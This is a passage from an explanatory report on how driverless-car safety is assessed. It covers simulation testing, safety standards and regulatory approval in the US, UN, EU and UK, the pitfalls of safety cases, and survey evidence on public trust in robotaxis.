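| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the top row is limited evidence of the software's skill. If a driver caused a crash by speeding or running a red light, replacing that driver with software that obeys the law removes the cause. The 39 simulations in the other row are a harder test, because another driver has already created the danger. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo from behind.

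The study also cannot reveal crashes that only a robotaxi would cause, because it reconstructs crashes that human drivers had. Such reconstructions would not include, for example, a car that passes a school bus because its software treats the bus as an obstacle.

Developers can also use simulation to compare the car with a better driver than the average one. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests use a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the developing conflict. No real driver stays that attentive for a whole trip, so this is a stricter standard than the human benchmark in the crash statistics. Waymo reported in 2022 that in a set of the reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver would have prevented 62.5% and Waymo's software 75%. Those percentages would fit 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, so the difference may be only two crashes.

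### Making rare events common

Engineers can also estimate a crash rate faster by simulating mostly dangerous situations and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose another driver cuts in front of the car once every 10,000 miles, and 1% of those cut-ins are severe. If the car crashes in 1% of severe cut-ins and never in the others, its crash rate from this cause is

(1/10,000) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 per 100 million miles

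Collecting 100 crashes from severe cut-ins on the road would take about 10 billion miles of driving. Simulating 10,000 severe cut-ins would produce about 100 crashes, enough to estimate the car's chance of crashing in such a cut-in to within about 20%.

This method is faster, but the other two numbers in the calculation have to come from somewhere else. If 3% of cut-ins are severe instead of the assumed 1%, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. A situation missing from the scenario library is worse, because it adds nothing to the estimated rate however many people it would hurt on the road.

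The simulator must also reproduce real driving conditions. A recording of real traffic shows how people reacted to what the car did that day. If the new software brakes earlier, the driver behind might brake too, but in a simple replay that driver carries on as before and hits the car. Engineers therefore need to model how people respond, and if the simulated drivers are more courteous than real ones, the software will look safer than it is. The simulated cameras must fail in the same ways as real ones, including in glare and heavy rain.

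Companies can test this by repeating some simulated runs on a track. Fremont and colleagues did so in the pedestrian experiment described earlier, and the car's paths on the track differed significantly from the simulated ones. Such a check is useful for the scenarios that engineers repeat, but it provides much less evidence about crashes too dangerous to stage with a real car, where simulation is most needed.

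### Four standards

Several standards describe what a safety case for a driverless car should cover. They address different ways a car can become dangerous.

| Standard | The danger it addresses | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Electronics or software malfunctions | A rating for each hazard, with stricter development and testing for the worse ones |
| ISO 21448 | Everything works as designed, but the design is not good enough for the situation | A search for scenarios that the sensors or software handle badly, including ones nobody has thought of yet |
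| ISO/PAS 8800 | A component that uses AI behaves unsafely | Safety requirements for the component, and evidence about its data, training, testing and later monitoring |
| UL 4600 | The overall argument for a driverless vehicle has gaps | A complete safety case, independent assessment and a process for learning from events in service |

A broken brake sensor would fall under ISO 26262. Uber's fatal crash in Tempe falls mainly under ISO 21448, because the software was working as built when it repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian. A company could therefore follow ISO 26262 carefully and still release a car with this flaw.

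None of the four sets an acceptable number of deaths per million miles for a driverless car. UL 4600 requires a company to explain and defend its own limit. This suits a fast-changing technology but makes it hard to compare companies that claim to follow the standard. American federal law does not require robotaxi companies to follow any of the four.

### Approval in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none yet tests how well an automated system drives. A company that installs driving software in a conventional car therefore needs no federal approval of its safety case, although a state such as California may require a permit. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall once the cars are in service.

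NHTSA reviews a vehicle more closely before deployment if it lacks equipment that the standards require. In summer 2026 it gave Zoox a temporary exemption to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that oversight of the fleet can change as the technology does.

NHTSA is also rewriting equipment rules that assume a human driver, and says that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. That would remove one of the few points at which the agency examines a robotaxi before deployment. A replacement may take longer than the rule changes, because the consortium NHTSA is funding to help develop the first performance standards has a three-year programme. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the planned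 requirements will govern how driverless cars behave on the road. American law requires safety standards to be objective, so it is difficult for NHTSA to base one on a safety case, which depends heavily on judgement.

The dispute over Tesla's Cybercab shows that regulators can begin enforcement after vehicles are already on the road. In September 2026 Bode, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, reported that NHTSA was investigating the robotaxis Tesla had deployed in Austin and accused the company of refusing to take part in the exemption process. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, said NHTSA had made clear in the Zoox case that it expected companies to use that process.

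Congress is considering a larger role for safety cases. The SELF DRIVE Act and its companion legislation would require manufacturers to use a safety case to certify their own systems and would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 vehicles to 90,000, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). The legislation passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February and was still pending before the full committee in May. A rival Senate bill would instead require manufacturers to define an operational design domain and forbid them to operate outside it.

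According to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026), the January draft of the SELF DRIVE Act also included quarterly reporting of miles driven with automation engaged. With those figures, outsiders could check the crash rates of companies other than Waymo after deployment, even if no outsider had examined their safety cases beforehand.

A bill published in May 2026 would require manufacturers of driverless trucks to argue that their trucks are at least as safe as human-driven ones and to show that the trucks can recognise school buses, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard, and manufacturers would still certify their own trucks.

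### Approval under the UN, EU and British rules

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, show that their simulations are credible, record safety data in the car and keep reporting on performance after deployment. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

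According to the meeting records collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. This avoids a fixed test that a company could train its software to pass. But the authorities have to make a difficult judgement, and in 2026 officials were still drafting guidance on how to interpret the rules.

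The forum adopted the requirements in two forms because its members approve cars differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which a public authority approves a vehicle design before sale and other participating countries recognise the decision. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to begin adopting some or all of the regulation into national law, but may decline if it explains why in writing. American support for the text therefore does not mean that American robotaxis now need approval.

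Because countries recognise each other's approvals, the work of the first authority to assess a car is especially important. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those in countries that receive an approved car. The British representative said it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer could therefore look for the least demanding authority, and passengers elsewhere would depend on that authority's ability to find a weak safety argument.

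The European Union incorporates UN vehicle regulations into its own type-approval system (European Commission, 2025). Under its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, national authorities examine the manufacturer's evidence before approval and receive reports afterwards. Member states still decide where driverless services may operate.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The goal is for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to introduce permits for pilot passenger services earlier.

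| Rules | Who judges the evidence before deployment | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Mainly the manufacturer; NHTSA for exemptions, and some states for permits | NHTSA can investigate and seek recalls |
| United Kingdom, once the Act is fully in force | The government | Inspectors investigate, and the government can suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| European Union | A national type-approval authority | The manufacturer reports, and authorities can act on unsafe vehicles |
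| UN Regulation 185 | The authority that grants the approval | The manufacturer monitors the cars and reports |

Early approval can stop a dangerous design before it hurts anyone, but the authority must decide with little or no driverless mileage. The American approach produces that mileage sooner but exposes the public to faults in the meantime. The UN rules also depend on what happens after approval, and the motoring organisation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

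### What can go wrong with a safety case

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so they can easily collect supporting evidence and explain away the rest. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, when the safety case was supposed to investigate whether it was.

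The manufacturer had prepared that safety case. The review also criticised the outside firm hired as an independent adviser for failing to check it properly. Robotaxi companies face a similar problem if they choose and pay their own auditors, since an auditor who keeps finding serious faults may not get the next contract. A paid auditor can still be honest, and can see confidential evidence that a public critic cannot. Regulators could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor themselves and charging the company for the work.

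Length is another problem. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *I came, I saw, I certified*, cite a preliminary safety case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces that ran to 200 pages. They say companies typically write safety cases as ordinary text, which can be ambiguous and full of cross-references. Diagrams make the structure easier to follow, but fully formal notations are unmanageable in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues, who use diagrams throughout, warn that a diagram is not enough, because the reasoning still needs a written explanation.

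Frequent software updates make a safety case harder to keep accurate. Under ISO 26262, engineers should update the case to reflect the effect of changes, but doing so by hand is slow and expensive. A company that updates its cars every few weeks may end up with a case that describes software no longer on the road. Sivakumar and colleagues want to automate more of this work. A tool could flag every claim that depends on a changed component, although a person would still have to decide whether the old evidence applied.

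Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby, addresses confirmation bias by requiring engineers to search for defeaters. They write down each serious doubt and either answer it with evidence or change the claim. They can also build a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops to look for defeaters in their templates, and invited British defence officials and outside specialists from the United States and Germany.

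Looking for reasons to reject a safety argument should find more mistakes than looking only for support. But it will miss any reason for doubt that nobody thinks of, and a team under pressure to release may accept weak answers to the doubts it lists. There is also no agreed way to add up the doubts that remain. Bloomfield and colleagues describe such calculations as a research topic and say that in many situations people simply judge that the doubts are no longer significant.

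*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes another response, which is to look for agreement between different kinds of evidence, such as proofs and tests. Agreement is more convincing if the methods could have failed separately. A proof and a simulation that both assume dry brakes can agree with each other and still be wrong about a wet road.

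Waymo says it published its approach partly to ease concerns about confirmation bias and selective reporting, according to Drive Sweden's *Waymo publishes blueprint autonomous vehicle safety*. Publishing the method lets others criticise it, but does not show them what evidence the company left out in a particular case. Waymo could also publish the crash rates and traffic violations it expects before each major release. Outsiders could then compare those predictions with what the cars did, and a badly wrong prediction would count against the safety case as well as the software.

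## What surveys and experiments say about public trust

Most people decide whether to ride in a driverless car without reading a safety case, a proof or a crash comparison. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026).

Pew Research Center (2026) asked "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" and offered five levels of comfort. 7% chose "extremely" or "very" comfortable and another 16% chose "somewhat", so the comfortable share is either 7% or 23%, depending on whether "somewhat" is counted.

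Comfort also differs from a judgement about safety, because someone might feel uneasy in a driverless car and still believe it drives well. In *Driverless Cars* (2026), YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens in May whether a car driven by an average person or a driverless car is currently safer to ride in. Of the respondents, 65% chose the car driven by a person, 7% chose the driverless car, and the rest saw no difference or were not sure.

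Waymo's record suggests the opposite, at least for injuries on city streets. But YouGov asked about "a driverless car", not a Waymo. Outsiders don't have the mileage data to calculate other companies' crash rates, so "not sure" is a reasonable answer for those companies' cars.

### Trends since 2018

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars every year since 2016. Because it changed its method, only its results from 2021 onward are comparable with each other, according to AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*. The share of drivers afraid of the technology rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. It was 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025.

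The 2025 survey had 1,095 respondents, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. If the 2024 sample was a similar size, the latest fall is only slightly larger than the changes that chance often produces. *AAA poll shows persistent US distrust of autonomous vehicles* (Burnett, 2025) reports that 13% of respondents trusted the vehicles and 26% were unsure, with the rest afraid. AAA Idaho combines the unsure with the afraid and calls 87% of drivers sceptical, which makes opposition look firmer than it is.

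AAA attributed the rise in fear over those years to well-publicised incidents. That may be right, but the 2023 jump came before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian that October. The next survey, published after the crash and the dispute over its disclosure, found slightly less fear. Regulators reacted strongly to Cruise's conduct, but the national figure shows no sign of a similar reaction.

James, in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, compares Gallup surveys from 2018 and October 2025. The share of Americans who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%, while the share who preferred all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%. By the second survey, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles, so a growing record was not enough by itself to persuade the public, though many people may never have heard of it.

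Opinion has since improved a little. YouGov asked many of the same questions in two polls eight months apart. The first, *Driverless Cars* (2025), had 1,164 respondents.

| Answer | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An average person's car is safer to ride in | 70% | 65% |
| A driverless car is safer to ride in | 7% | 7% |
| Widespread use would increase deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
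| Widespread use would decrease them | 16% | 21% |
| Support driverless taxis in my city or town | 24% | 31% |
| Oppose them | 58% | 51% |
| Driverless taxis are available in my city or town | 12% | 19% |

Given the two polls' margins of error, a change must exceed about five points to be distinguishable from chance. The share of people expecting more deaths and the share opposing local robotaxis both fell by more than that. The share who think a driverless car is the safer ride did not change. Waymo's school-bus recall happened between the two polls, so bad publicity did not prevent the improvement, though it may have slowed it.

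Attitudes also differ between countries. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a 2026 YouGov study of eight countries. In Singapore, 43% said they would feel comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain. Few Britons could have ridden in one, because London had licensed its first robotaxis only in August.

### People who have ridden in one

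Surveys differ on how many Americans have ridden in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports 7%, from a survey of 8,567 adults by a national transport research centre. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports 18%, from a survey by Cox Automotive, which provides services to the car trade.

| Poll | What respondents reported | Share |
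|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 2026 | Having already ridden in a driverless car | 4% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Ever riding in "a car that drives itself without a driver" | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February and March 2026 | Having ridden in an autonomous vehicle | 7% |
| Gallup, October 2025 | Having ever ridden in a driverless car | 10% |
| Cox, 2026 | Having used a robotaxi | 18% |

Some respondents may be counting rides in a friend's Tesla with a human supervising it, so some of the "riders" in these comparisons may never have been in a car without a driver. This cannot fully explain the differences between the polls, because the poll with the narrowest description reported the highest figure. The polls may also have reached different kinds of people.

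People who have ridden in an autonomous vehicle are much more positive about them than people who have not. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders. Pew surveyed only about 250 riders, so the 40% could be off by around seven points, but that is small next to the 35-point gap. Batur and Pendyala, who also counted "somewhat comfortable" answers, found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would feel comfortable riding alone.

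Batur and Pendyala describe riding experience as the strongest predictor of comfort, but this doesn't show that riding makes people comfortable. People choose whether to ride, and those who already like the idea are more likely to try it. According to their percentages, about 20% of the people who feel comfortable have ridden, compared with 2.6% of the rest. For self-selection alone to explain this gap, comfortable people would have to be about eight times as likely as the rest to try a ride.

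Other differences in the same survey are about as large. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 64, and people with graduate degrees were almost six times as likely as those with some college education or an associate degree. Self-selection could account for much of the gap, and conceivably all of it.

Cox asked riders whether they had changed their minds, which is more informative. 83% said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Riding probably reassures many people who try it. But the figure relies on riders' memories of what they used to think, and nobody knows whether people who have refused to ride would react the same way.

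Living near robotaxis seems to raise trust less than riding in them does. Waymo serves much of Los Angeles, but MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most county residents remained sceptical of such services' safety and only 5% had recently used one. The survey covered 1,280 people between February and May 2026. In YouGov's May poll, 64% of people in the West, where robotaxi services are concentrated, were worried about driverless cars, compared with 74% in the Northeast. The regions differ in many other ways, so this modest gap may have little to do with seeing the cars.

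A rider's confidence is also weak evidence that the car is safe. If a robotaxi had 100 times the injury-crash rate of human drivers, someone who took 20 five-mile trips in it would still have about a 96% chance of completing them all without an injury crash. Passengers can learn from their own trips whether the car brakes smoothly and finds the right address, but not how often it hurts people.

Good rides might even encourage over-trust. About one in five of Batur and Pendyala's respondents said they would cross in front of a car more readily if it was driving itself, and riders were roughly three times as likely as others to agree, although a pleasant trip is a poor reason to step in front of a self-driving car.

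### How safe people want the cars to be

Cox found that 64% of people who had never used a robotaxi wanted an autonomous vehicle to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. The phrase does not specify how much safer, so it is unclear whether an 82% reduction in injury crashes would satisfy them.

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices, thinks the public holds driverless cars to an unfair standard. Its chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, argued in GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) that people have expected these cars to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. He says the standard should be "progress, not perfection," and wants officials to judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles rather than by a viral video or a single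 incident.

Adkins is right that it is unreasonable to demand perfection from a technology that could reduce injuries, but the polls do not show that most people demand it. Most of YouGov's respondents thought a human-driven car was safer today, and someone who believes that can reject robotaxis while holding them to the same standard as human drivers. A double standard would show up among people who accept that robotaxis crash less and still want them banned, but YouGov's published results do not separate that group. An experiment could test for a double standard by describing the same crash to two randomly chosen groups, with a human driving in one version and software in the other, and comparing how harshly each group judged it.

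People might also reject a car that drives better than the average driver because they think they do too. Most of them could be right, because a few bad drivers can raise the average number of crashes. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are better than average. A careful driver therefore has good reason to want a robotaxi to be better than average. Some people probably overrate themselves, though, since it is hard to judge one's own driving.

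YouGov's polls suggest that this self-confidence explains only a small part of the resistance, because most respondents thought a human-driven car was safer even when someone else was driving it. In May 2026, 65% called the human-driven car safer when the driver was "an average person", compared with 72% when they were driving it themselves. The gap was about the same in September 2025, at 70% and 76%.

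In the May poll, 62% said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, almost the same as the 61% who would feel unsafe as a passenger. Unlike passengers, who can choose another taxi, pedestrians cannot choose which cars are on the street. People living under a drone route also lack that choice, and they have even less opportunity to become familiar with the machine by using it. However, these polls are about cars, and people who fear a two-tonne vehicle at a crossing may not fear a parcel drone overhead.

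### Would independent scrutiny earn more trust?

Most people could not check the proof behind a safe following distance or decide whether Waymo uses the right benchmark for San Francisco, so they have to judge by who produced the evidence, whether anyone without a stake in the result can inspect it, and what happens after a failure. If they do judge this way, neither a proof nor a mileage total is enough to earn public trust, because a company can produce either and withhold the details. Cruise's incomplete account of its crash gave regulators a reason to doubt its other claims, and more miles without a crash would not have removed that doubt.

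Polls show strong demand for outside control. Three-quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and those who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were no less likely to think so. In YouGov's May poll, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6% wanted less. Uneventful rides may make people more willing to use the cars, but they do not seem to reduce demand for oversight from outside the companies.

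The poll in Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) comes closest to measuring what would reassure people. In the poll, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Seventy-eight percent supported requiring companies to report crashes, and 74% wanted manufacturers to disclose the conditions in which their cars can drive safely and to keep the cars within those limits.

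The group that commissioned the poll campaigns for such rules, and people can easily agree to a safeguard when nobody mentions its cost or any delay it might cause. People who say a rule would address a concern may also still be unwilling to ride in the car. In an August 2025 YouGov poll of 1,002 adults, 53% said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, and 78% said they would choose a human driver even if cost and convenience were equal.

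The opposing view, that people will come to trust the cars once they are familiar and have a good record, also has some support. Opinion improved between YouGov's two polls even though the United States still had no federal standard for how an automated system drives, and most riders say that riding in one improved their view. People use lifts every day without knowing who inspected them. But lifts may run without incident partly because someone does inspect them, so this trust may depend on scrutiny that the public never notices.

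None of these polls showed different evidence to randomly assigned groups and compared how much each group then trusted the cars, so they cannot show whether a proof, mileage or an independent audit persuades people most. The claim that neither proof nor mileage is enough on its own to earn public trust therefore rests on argument rather than measurement.

In a suitable experiment, researchers could give one group crash statistics, another a certified proof, a third an independent audit and a fourth an honest explanation of a past failure, and compare them with a fifth group that saw none of these. Detecting a rise in trust from 30% to 40% with 80% power would take about 360 people per group, or 1,800 in all, which is only about a third of Pew's sample. Researchers could then offer everyone a free ride to see whether the people who said they trusted the car would get into it.

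If outside scrutiny helps, someone has to provide it in a form the public can use. Topcu and colleagues proposed a network of research institutes, partly to give the public and policymakers an objective source of information. They also expected the level of assurance people accept to change as the benefits and risks become clearer. An institute with no cars to sell could explain why the choice of benchmark matters, though people would still have to trust it.

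Some objections to driverless cars are economic. Researchers at the University of California San Diego analysed answers from 4,631 American adults and found that about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs and 46% expected them to widen the income gap, according to KPBS (2026). The answers date from late 2021 (HealthDay, 2026), but the concern has lasted. In YouGov's May 2026 poll, 59% named job losses as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. A taxi driver who accepts all of Waymo's safety data may still have good reason to oppose driverless taxis.
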